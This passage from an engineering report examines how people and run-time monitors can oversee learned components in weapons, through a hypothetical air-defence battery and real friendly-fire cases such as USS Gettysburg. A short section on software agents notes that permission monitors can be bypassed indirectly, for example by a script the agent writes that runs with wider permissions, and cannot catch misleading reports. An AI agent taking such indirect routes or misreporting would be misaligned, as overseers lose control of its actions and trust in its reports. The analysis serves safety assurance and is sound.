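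These results are encouraging for operators who know their job and care about the outcome. Patriot crews cared, because their own lives were at stake, but the Army had given them too little training to know when to doubt the computer. They also had little information besides what the computer showed them. An expert reviewing a medical scan can look at the scan itself, whereas the fictional battery's operator may see only a symbol. The experiments therefore support giving operators evidence to check and time to check it more than they support ten-second approval.

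Better automation can make the operator less effective. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct labels has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

Suppose the battery's first network wrongly labels 100 of 10,000 friendly tracks as hostile, and operators catch half of those errors. They would approve firing at 50 friendly aircraft. An improved network makes only ten errors, but operators now trust it and catch just one of them, so they approve firing at nine. The battery is much safer than before, but a safety engineer who assumed that operators would still catch half of the errors would have predicted that they would approve firing at only five friendly aircraft.

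### Misidentification in the 2026 war with Iran

People can misidentify targets without being misled by a classifier. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 did not know it was American. Two incidents from the 2026 war with Iran may be further examples, although little is public about either.

On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), published the next day, describes simultaneous attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and reports that the cause is under investigation. It does not name the weapon or explain how automated it was. The losses show that friendly fire remains a serious danger in crowded airspace, but it is unclear from this account whether a person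 or a computer made the first mistake.

A US F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December, and its pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it incorrectly. A full investigation is under way, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The other aircraft's pilot may have misidentified the F-16, or may have relied on a track or an order from elsewhere.

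If people often make such mistakes on their own, a weapon with an imperfect classifier could still be an improvement. Designers can test this by giving the same recorded tracks to a crew alone, the network alone, and a crew using the network. For the hypothetical battery, if the crew using the network lets through as many false hostile labels as the network alone, the operator is not improving the identification.

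During the same war, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps staff find and select targets. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published any findings by 26 November.

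Without those findings, nobody outside the military can tell whether the AI proposed the school as a target, repeated an old error from a database, or had no part in the mistake. These possibilities need different remedies. If an old record listed the school as a military building, a person could have read the recommendation carefully and still approved it. Someone who checked recent imagery might have caught the error.

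The speed of such systems makes these checks harder. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an Army unit used Maven to do with 20 people the work that had required more than 2,000 in a targeting cell during the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those people presumably did routine work that a computer does better. But each of them could also have noticed a problem, so a program that removes them should identify which checks were lost with them.

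### When an operator counts as a safeguard

The accidents and experiments suggest that a program should count an operator's approval as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time, independent information, practice at catching errors, and real authority to refuse.

Designers should measure how long trained crews take to check a track, and allow for the slower crews. Suppose the example battery's crews need 25 seconds to compare a track with headquarters' radar picture. For a missile flying at 300 metres per second, the console would then have to prompt the operator when the missile was 11.9 kilometres from the airfield, compared with 7.4 kilometres under the ten-second rule. The radar might not detect a low-flying missile that early.

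A helicopter flying at 70 metres per second would cover only 2.3 kilometres in the same 33 seconds. The battery could therefore give the operator the full 25 seconds for slow tracks and still stop a drone flying at that speed. This would protect helicopters with dead transponders, which are among the aircraft the network is most likely to mislabel. It would give much less protection to a friendly jet that flies almost as fast as a missile.

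The extra time is useful only if the operator has independent information. The network's label, the track's speed and the IFF reply all come from the battery's own equipment, so a fault there could affect everything on the console. Headquarters' picture is an independent check only if it comes from other radars or flight plans, rather than from the track the battery sent. That picture should appear beside the label without the operator having to ask for it, because on Vincennes the correct height was available to anyone who looked at the right console, and this did not prevent the shootdown.

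Crews also need practice with wrong labels, because if every prompt in training is a real attack, operators learn that approving is always right. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US forces in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. Department of Defense investigators suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. Trainers could similarly add false hostile labels to the battery's exercises.

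The same exercises can measure how much credit an operator deserves. If crews reject all 29 false labels in a set of independent trials, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that crews miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. Some fault trees use an operator error rate of one in 1,000. To support that rate with the same confidence, testers would need to see crews reject about 3,000 false labels without a mistake. No program is likely to run that many realistic trials, so engineers should be wary of assuming such a low error rate for a ten-second decision.

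Hawley writes that Patriot crews before 2003 were trained to trust the system without question. Operators trained this way may have a formal right to refuse an engagement but will seldom use it. The battery's commander would need to make clear when crews should hold fire, and accept that a reasonable refusal will sometimes let a missile through. After exercises, instructors should review approvals as closely as refusals. People outside the firing unit, such as the captain of USS Sides, also need a quick way to object and a clear duty to do so.

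The example battery does not yet meet these conditions. Its operator has ten seconds, little information beyond the label and no record of catching planted errors. Requiring the operator's approval still helps, because the battery cannot fire while nobody is at the console. If the battery instead fired unless someone objected, an absent or distracted operator would provide no protection.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time, information or training for that judgement. Air defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley writes was never clearly defined. Developers claimed to meet it even when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A related law on missile defence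 required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", which addresses who decides but not whether that person can judge well.

One reason to keep the standard flexible is that a fixed rule requiring an operator to study every target for 25 seconds would leave the battery unable to stop fast missiles. Human judgement can also come earlier, when a commander decides where to place the battery, which mode to use and when to hold fire. A commander who knows that friendly helicopters will return at noon can order the battery not to fire at slow tracks around then, and has hours to consider the risk from enemy drones. That decision could protect the helicopters better than an operator's approval. The battery's designers should therefore have to show which decisions prevent which mishaps, and test the people who make those decisions under the conditions they will face.

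## Run-time limits on a learned component

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex component, such as a neural network, when that component nears a defined unsafe limit. A computer can check a command in a fraction of a second, while an operator with ten seconds may be too slow to catch a wrong one. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup that takes over, both of which can be ordinary code. They then need much less evidence about the neural network, which they cannot review line by line.

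### How the monitor works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide the design into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and the logic that switches between the controllers. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the monitor uses only its commands and the state of the aircraft. One common version repeats these steps many times a second:

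1. The network proposes a command, such as pitching the nose down.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the aircraft a moment later.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
4. If the simulated path clears the ground by a set margin, the network's command goes through to the controls.
5. If it does not, the backup controller flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

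If the aircraft starts where the backup manoeuvre would work, every command the run-time check allows leaves it where the manoeuvre would still work. This is true however bad the network's commands are, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

The monitor has to simulate the manoeuvre because an aircraft can still be above the ground but already certain to hit it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car doing 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

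Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at a steady 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If the monitor, the controls and the roll to level wings take 1.5 seconds in total, the aircraft drops 150 metres before it starts to pull up. It then pulls up at 5g. About 1g of that only offsets gravity, which leaves 4g to bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of:

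200² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

Levelling out along that curve takes another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. With a 50-metre margin, the monitor must switch at 337 metres. A steeper dive needs much more height:

| Dive angle | Lost before the pull-up (metres) | Lost during the pull-up (metres) | Margin (metres) | Switching height (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 150 | 137 | 50 | 337 |
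| 60° | 260 | 510 | 50 | 820 |

An engineer who forgot the 1.5-second delay would set the first limit at 187 metres, and the aircraft would hit the ground while pulling up. Even with the correct limit, an extra half-second of delay would use up the whole margin in the shallower dive.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used this design on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the primary controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

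In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved since 2014, but that count is several years old and the total may now be higher.

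Preventing collisions came third in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots can switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide how long the system could safely wait. The researchers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. The 50-metre margin in the 30-degree dive corresponds to half a second, so it would meet that criterion.

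Auto GCAS also has to check its own sensors, because if the navigation system failed, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. A fault in a supporting system therefore prevents automatic recovery. A human pilot can keep flying without the protection, but a neural network that depended on the monitor would need another fallback.

The same difference affects how reliable the monitor must be. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS's reliability as 98 percent. Suppose this means that it works 98 times out of 100 when needed. If a human pilot needed it once in 100,000 flights, the aircraft would crash about once in five million flights. If a network needed it once in 100 flights, the aircraft would crash about once in 5,000. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

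### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned agents first flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems in flights against simulated opponents, but some differences from the simulation results. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in 2023, and such tests continued in 2024.

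Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that the X-62A aircraft keeps experiments within a smaller range of manoeuvres than an ordinary F-16 can fly. If experimental software crosses one of the limits, a safety trip disconnects it and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time.

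Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were on a collision course, they would have been 1.1 seconds from impact, leaving a safety pilot almost no time to intervene. Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video for the claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

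The 21 flights showed that a careful team could test this kind of AI safely. Kohler says they proved that it can be used safely in aviation, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all of them had used the same software and none had failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure would be about 13 percent per flight. In fact, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign.

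In September 2024, the X-62A also tested a monitor that blends commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it gradually shifts control from the pilot to a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the backup manoeuvre would leave plenty of room, and rises to 1 at the limit. A pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force at 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the monitor kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The monitor passed every test, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the controls lagged behind the commands. This overshoot could not happen in the team's simplified mathematical model, so engineers have to check the model against the real aircraft and leave a margin for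 the difference.

Singletary and colleagues used a human pilot, so the flights did not test the monitor against a learned agent's mistakes. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar monitor with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. More flights would help, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that development flights cover only a few encounters, chosen so that the aircraft can always stay safely apart.

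The next step is to give learned agents the sensors of a combat aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A follow-on program, VENOM, plans to feed agents sensor data from F-16s in their operational configuration. This will also make run-time monitoring harder, because the distance to a collision can be difficult to measure when an opponent hides its position or jams the radar.

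### Where the method stops

Auto GCAS works because instruments can measure height and speed and because climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe, but the hypothetical air defence battery has neither advantage.

The network's worst error is to label a friendly aircraft hostile, and no sensor reading directly reveals that error. The radar measures position and speed, and an unanswered IFF query shows only that no reply arrived. A monitor would have to work out the aircraft's identity from much the same data as the network. If simple rules could identify aircraft reliably, the battery would not need a network. Patriot used simple rules of this kind in 2003 when it misclassified a Tornado aircraft as a missile.

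Holding fire is a safe fallback only while the battery still has time to shoot. A weapon 7.4 kilometres from the airfield is 5.4 kilometres from the last point where it can be safely intercepted. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 18 seconds, and a drone flying at 70 metres per second covers it in 77. If the interceptor's flight takes eight seconds, the battery can wait only ten seconds for the missile but about 69 for the drone. After that, holding fire lets the weapon through. An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS usually takes a few seconds of a pilot's mission, whereas a monitor that wrongly blocks the battery could cause deaths at the airfield.

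Aircraft monitors can face conflicting limits too. If a jet is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one design described by Hobbs and colleagues gives priority to avoiding the ground, even if the jet crosses the boundary. The battery's designers cannot rank their limits as easily, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are both catastrophic.

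### No-fire sectors, corridors and engagement limits

Designers can still restrict where, when and how often the battery fires, since a computer can measure all three. These limits can protect some friendly aircraft even if the network mislabels them.

A no-fire sector blocks launches towards a fixed place or route, such as a civilian airway. For a gun, the computer can check where the barrel is pointing. A guided missile can turn after launch, so the battery's computer would have to check the predicted interception point and where debris might fall.

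After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended a safe return corridor, which protects aircraft that follow an agreed route. The corridor needs a margin for movement, just as the diving aircraft does, because a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second covers two kilometres during the interceptor's eight-second flight. A jet just outside the corridor at launch could therefore be well inside it at impact. Adding two kilometres on each side would turn a four-kilometre corridor into an eight-kilometre gap in the airfield's defences.

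An enemy who discovers the corridor can send missiles down it. To reduce this risk, planners can open the corridor only when friendly aircraft are due and move it often, but every battery and pilot then needs the current schedule. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a relayed link to its headquarters, so it might have struggled to keep up with the changes. A corridor also doesn't protect a damaged aircraft that flies outside it to take the shortest way home.

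The third kind of restriction is an engagement limit, such as a maximum of two launches before headquarters must renew permission. This could stop a repeated error from destroying a whole friendly formation, though it would not save the first aircraft. In a Patriot exercise before the 2003 war, one battery would have shot down four F-16s. But an enemy could use up the launches by sending two cheap drones, then follow them with a missile.

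### The Lohatla accident

A firing limit can itself fail. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at South Africa's Lohatla training centre swung round and fired along its own line of guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Defence minister Lekota told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns had stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels within preset boundaries. The crews were using manual mode that day, in which they aimed each gun and clamped it in position. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst.

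In *Lekota*, Semono (2008) reports that a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between the gearbox that turned the gun and a selector lever had broken. The lever apparently switched between hand and motor drive. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns. The board recommended a redesign and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

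Two days before the accident, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns in the same exercise without trouble. This was weak evidence about the pins, because a gun with a broken pin can fire normally until the pin has to hold it still.

Early reports described the weapon as a computerised gun that had gone out of control. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police and the board cleared the software and found no negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc.

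The public record doesn't contain enough information to settle this. A ministry spokesman said the full report was unlikely to be released, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Under a later minister, an opposition politician was still demanding the report's release and asking why the gun's fixed safety pins had not kept the gun within its firing area, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

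Accounts disagree even about how many shots the gun fired and how quickly. Lekota said that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says it took an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds, and an early Mail & Guardian story describes hundreds. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, so 15 shots from one barrel should take about a second and a half, which makes even the official figure of under a second look wrong.

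The computerised boundaries applied in only one mode, and the clamp did not keep the gun pointing at its target. A separate sensor that cut off firing whenever the barrel left its arc could have prevented the deaths, even with a broken gearbox. Engineers would have to make sure it worked in both modes, and crews would have to test it after every repair.

### Limits for the example battery

The hypothetical battery's designers could put its corridor interlock and other firing limits in a separate computer between the operator's console and the launcher, so that the limits apply in every mode.

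The computer could also enforce the 25-second operator check for slow tracks, since the battery can wait 69 seconds before engaging a drone. If headquarters had not answered when the time ran out, the operator would still have to choose between two dangers.

The separate computer would have nothing useful to check for a fast track outside the corridors. The network's label and the operator's ten-second decision would still determine whether the battery fired at a friendly jet. The team could use the firing limits to argue for less analysis of the network only where those limits prevent the mishap, so the network as a whole would keep its most demanding rating.

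### Software agents

Developers can restrict a software agent in a similar way, with a monitor that checks each command against a list of permissions. The monitor can easily check which file a command would delete or how much money it would send, but it cannot easily tell whether a report the agent is allowed to write is misleading.

Refusing a command is usually a safer fallback for a software agent than for an air defence battery, because most office tasks can wait for a person. However, stopping an agent halfway through changing a live database could leave the records unusable. The permissions also have to cover indirect routes, such as a script the agent writes that another program runs with wider permissions.

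## Integration, updates and known faults in service

The hypothetical air defence battery depends on information from headquarters, aircraft transponders and other radars. Separate programs develop these systems, and each system can pass its own certification even if the combination is unsafe.

### Separately certified systems

Suppose the battery's IFF software now sends one code when an aircraft does not answer a query and another when the battery could not query it. Headquarters runs an older program that recognises only "reply" and "no reply", and it treats the new code as "no reply". It therefore shows a helicopter that nobody has queried as one that did not answer, and sends this assessment back to the battery. To the operator, this looks like an independent assessment. Both programs meet their specifications, because headquarters bought its software before anyone had thought of the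 new code.

Engineers use system-of-systems hazard analysis to look for dangers like this. For each message that passes between systems, they identify the assumptions built into the receiver and what would happen if the message were missing, late, out of date or in another format. They also look for physical effects, such as one radar interfering with another, and check who can order everyone to stop firing. This analysis is optional under MIL-STD-882E, and a contract normally covers only one weapon. Nobody may therefore be responsible for a hazard that arises between two weapons, as with Patriot's isolation from other systems in 2003.

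In interoperability testing, testers connect the real systems and check that they exchange information correctly, ideally with some of the links failing. The number of software version combinations grows quickly. Six systems with three versions each in service have 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations. Configuration control reduces this number. The military approves one set of versions, records what each unit is running, and forbids unauthorized changes, so testers can concentrate on the approved set.

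The records also need to include faults, because a unit with the right software but a failing data link is no longer in the condition that testers approved.

### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and both men survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew also targeted a third jet, but someone on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO (2025).

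Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected, and the jets were returning to the carrier.

The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and all of them had problems that night. The Navy released its redacted investigation in December 2025, and the fullest accounts of the faults are in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*:

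| Source of information | What it should provide | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | An average of 11 failures a day in the previous week, and five in the last five hours |
| Link 16 data link | The position and identity that each friendly aircraft reports | Frequent losses in the preceding days and hours |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | A shared track built from several ships' and aircraft's radars | Known faults, and IFF replies that did not match its tracks |
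| The ship's own radar | A continuous track | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
| E-2D early warning aircraft | A separate radar view from above | Radar problems |

Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and IFF was failing, but the operators on duty expected both to be working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had recently taken over in a shift change. According to Air Force Times, they also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown".

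According to Shukla's timeline, the crew detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 UTC, fired the first missile in self-defence about a minute later, and fired the second about 40 seconds after that. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier to land.

People elsewhere in the strike group could have intervened. Under an arrangement called command by negation, Gettysburg's captain could fire without permission unless a superior objected. A military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the missiles were supposed to be, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The officer running the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming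 missiles during chaotic night*. The admiral would have had only the 40 seconds between launches to recognise the mistake.

The group had little practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea a few days before the shootdown. The cruiser was the first ship to come out of a years-long modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). Gettysburg took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. Shukla writes that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which did not cover the plan for defensive fighters or the zones where ships and fighters would share responsibility. When the carrier reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defence that evening, Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called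 superiors to raise concerns.

### The captain and the software

Investigators blamed the captain most. They concluded that he could have understood and reduced the risk from both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that crews relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues challenging a mistake.

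The captain left the post in January 2025. Air Force Times says the captain was relieved, while The Washington Times says the departure followed a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published what disciplinary action it took.

On the day the Navy released the report, a Navy officer told TWZ that the software fault affecting how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that more than 30 of its ships had used in the recent fighting. It also started 15 training initiatives.

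The finding against the captain is partly reasonable, because people on the ship and elsewhere in the group had enough information to stop the launch. But replacing the captain could not fix the software on other ships, whose crews might have encountered the same fault under similar pressure.

### Why known faults did not restrict use

The strike group's standing orders required all US units to have fully working IFF. Shukla writes that Gettysburg's crew broke those orders by not reporting the last five failures. Published accounts mention no rule about what the ship had to stop doing if its IFF was unreliable. The Navy could have required a second source of identification before each launch, or given another ship responsibility for air defence. Either rule would have had drawbacks during a missile attack, but commanders could have weighed them beforehand.

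The Navy's definition of a "casualty" may have made recurring faults easier to overlook. Shukla quotes a Navy manual that defines the term as a malfunction that affects a unit's main mission and that the crew cannot correct within a set time. Taken literally, this excludes a fault that clears after a reset, even if it returns several times a day. The crew could also get used to such a fault because most resets worked and most failures had no consequences. Patriot crews had similarly learned to tolerate false missile tracks that usually corrected themselves.

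The crew may not have known about some faults. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, argued this in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the Navy released its report. He writes that the Navy's engineers decide which software faults they must fix before delivery and do not tell ships about the others. In this case, he says, one program sometimes failed to pass on IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions. He relied on unnamed sources, and the public parts of the investigation do not confirm every detail.

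If Eyer is right, the crew had fewer independent safeguards than they appeared to have. If each kind of message failed to identify a friendly jet one time in 20, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 8,000. If a single faulty program blocked them all, they could fail together as often as one time in 20. Eyer also writes that the ship automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it gets a valid friendly reply, but this interlock offers no protection when the faulty program holds up the reply.

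Separate risk assessments can miss such a combination. Each official might tolerate one fault because other equipment would compensate, without knowing that it was failing too. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess "the total risk accumulated" from the strike group's equipment and proficiency combined.

The Navy also repeatedly fielded software with open problems. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says that tests in fiscal year 2023 raised concerns about the stability of software in the Aegis display system and the ships' main radar. DOT&E repeated these concerns in 2024 and in its 2025 assessment. It is unclear whether Gettysburg was running the versions DOT&E assessed, and the concerns were not about IFF.

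The Navy has reasons to sail with imperfect software. All large programs have faults, and keeping a cruiser in port leaves other ships less protected. Eyer says the Navy has too few cruisers and carriers to hold one back for more training. Even so, managers who accept a known fault can tell the crew about it, explain what the crew must do differently, and set a date for fixing it.

### Rechecking a software change

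Engineers have to check each corrected version before military units use it. They begin with impact analysis, a search for everything the change could affect. For written code, they can follow the traces between requirements, design, code and tests.

Suppose the example battery's designers extend the operator's time limit for slow tracks from 10 to 25 seconds. The traces lead to the timing module, the console countdown, the calculation of the last safe moment to launch, and the hazard of approving too late. Engineers would also check whether the modules share memory or processor time with others, because a change can have side effects outside its own trace. If they find none, they have good reason to leave the IFF software alone.

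Testers then run new tests on the changed functions and repeat older ones, called regression tests, to check that the change has not broken anything. If the change affects a message to another system, they must also repeat the interoperability tests. Safety engineers update the hazard records, and an official may have to accept the risk again. The battery would also need new approval for its materiel release if the change went beyond what the Army had already approved.

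Programs under pressure may skip some of this. DOT&E's *F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler* reports that the Navy stopped operational tests of a software update for these jets in 2022 because of severe deficiencies. The Navy fielded the update the following fiscal year without completing the approved test plan. In April 2023, it released the first part of the next update without any operational tests. No public evidence connects either update to the Gettysburg shootdown.

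### Why retraining is different

This kind of impact analysis does not work for retraining, because a neural network uses the same weights for many different tracks. An engineer can list the recordings that developers added, but cannot tell from that list which labels will change.

The simple classifier from the robustness example shows the problem. It scores a track as 2 × speed − height and labels it hostile if the score is positive. A friendly helicopter at speed 0.3 and height 0.1 scores 0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it hostile.

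Developers retrain the classifier on the helicopter alone. On each pass, the training program subtracts 0.3 from the speed weight and 0.1 from the height weight, and it stops when the score falls below zero. After six passes, the weights are 0.2 and −1.6. The helicopter now gets the right label, but a diving missile gets the wrong one. The developers try again with both recordings and find weights of −1 and 2, which label both correctly:

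| Track | Speed | Height | Original weights | Retrained on helicopter | Retrained on helicopter and diving missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly helicopter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 (hostile, wrong) | −0.10 (friendly) | −0.1 (friendly) |
| Diving missile | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 (hostile) | −0.62 (friendly, wrong) | 0.1 (hostile) |
| Low-flying missile | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 (hostile) | 0.02 (hostile) | −0.7 (friendly, wrong) |

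The last version passes every test the developers ran, but it would let a low-flying missile through. This classifier is too simple to label all three tracks correctly, whatever its two weights are. The invented battery's network has far more weights and could probably learn all three, but retraining could still change its labels for tracks that nobody thought to test.

Developers can reduce the danger by training on old and new recordings together. This protects performance on tracks that resemble the old recordings, but offers less assurance about cases missing from them.

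### Controlling updates to a network

The simplest remedy is to freeze the network and retrain it only when there is a strong reason. The existing test evidence then stays valid as long as the operating conditions don't change. But if the enemy introduces a drone that the network labels friendly, leaving the network unchanged becomes a hazard. The fictional battery's designers could first add a conventional rule-based alarm for tracks that behave like the new drone. They can analyse the rule quickly while the retrained network goes through fuller tests.

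When developers do retrain, testers can run the old and new networks on a fixed regression set. They need to compare individual labels because the total number of errors can fall even when the new network makes errors the old one did not. Suppose the old network mislabels 300 of 10,000 tracks and the new one mislabels 250. The new network may have fixed 170 errors and introduced 120. If all 120 involve one type of allied helicopter, the battery has become more dangerous to that helicopter even though the network's accuracy has risen from 97 to 97.5 percent.

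As with other test data, testers should keep part of the regression set hidden from developers and replace any recordings that become familiar. For the most serious errors, they could require an explanation and a fresh decision about the risk if an update introduces even one new hostile label on a known friendly track.

Programs can also agree in advance on a plan for changes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. For the battery, a plan might let developers add more recordings of aircraft types already in the training data, as long as the inputs, labels and design of the network stay the same. It would specify the tests, the error limit for each aircraft type and the person who can reject the update. Adding a new aircraft type, or letting the battery fire without the operator's approval, would need a full review.

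A plan like this saves time on paperwork and on arguing about which tests to run. It doesn't make the effects of retraining more predictable, so reviewers should approve it only if its tests could detect a dangerous change.

Before letting a new network influence firing, the army could run it alongside the old one on live tracks. If the two disagree on 0.5 percent of 20,000 tracks, people have a manageable 100 cases to examine, all from real operations. The comparison would still miss errors that both networks share, and peacetime traffic may contain few tracks like those in an attack.

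Monitoring has to continue after the update. The battery can record missing IFF replies, changes in the share of tracks given each label, and prompts the operator rejects. Later flight records can reveal some wrong labels missed at the time. Gettysburg's crew had logged their IFF failures, so records alone are not enough. The battery's program should also decide beforehand how many failures trigger a restriction. For example, after three IFF failures in an hour, the computer could require headquarters to confirm every slow track until technicians find the cause. The crew would also need a tested earlier version of the software to return to if an update goes wrong.

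A general-purpose model from an outside supplier needs the same control over versions. If the battery's language-model assistant ran on a commercial service, the supplier could change its behaviour without the army changing any code. The contract would have to fix the version and give the program time to test any replacement.

### The September 2026 software guidance

The Pentagon now wants software to change much more often. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September and covers everything from software embedded in equipment to commercial online services. It tells teams to treat software as never finished and to release working versions frequently, and it encourages them to use AI to write code.

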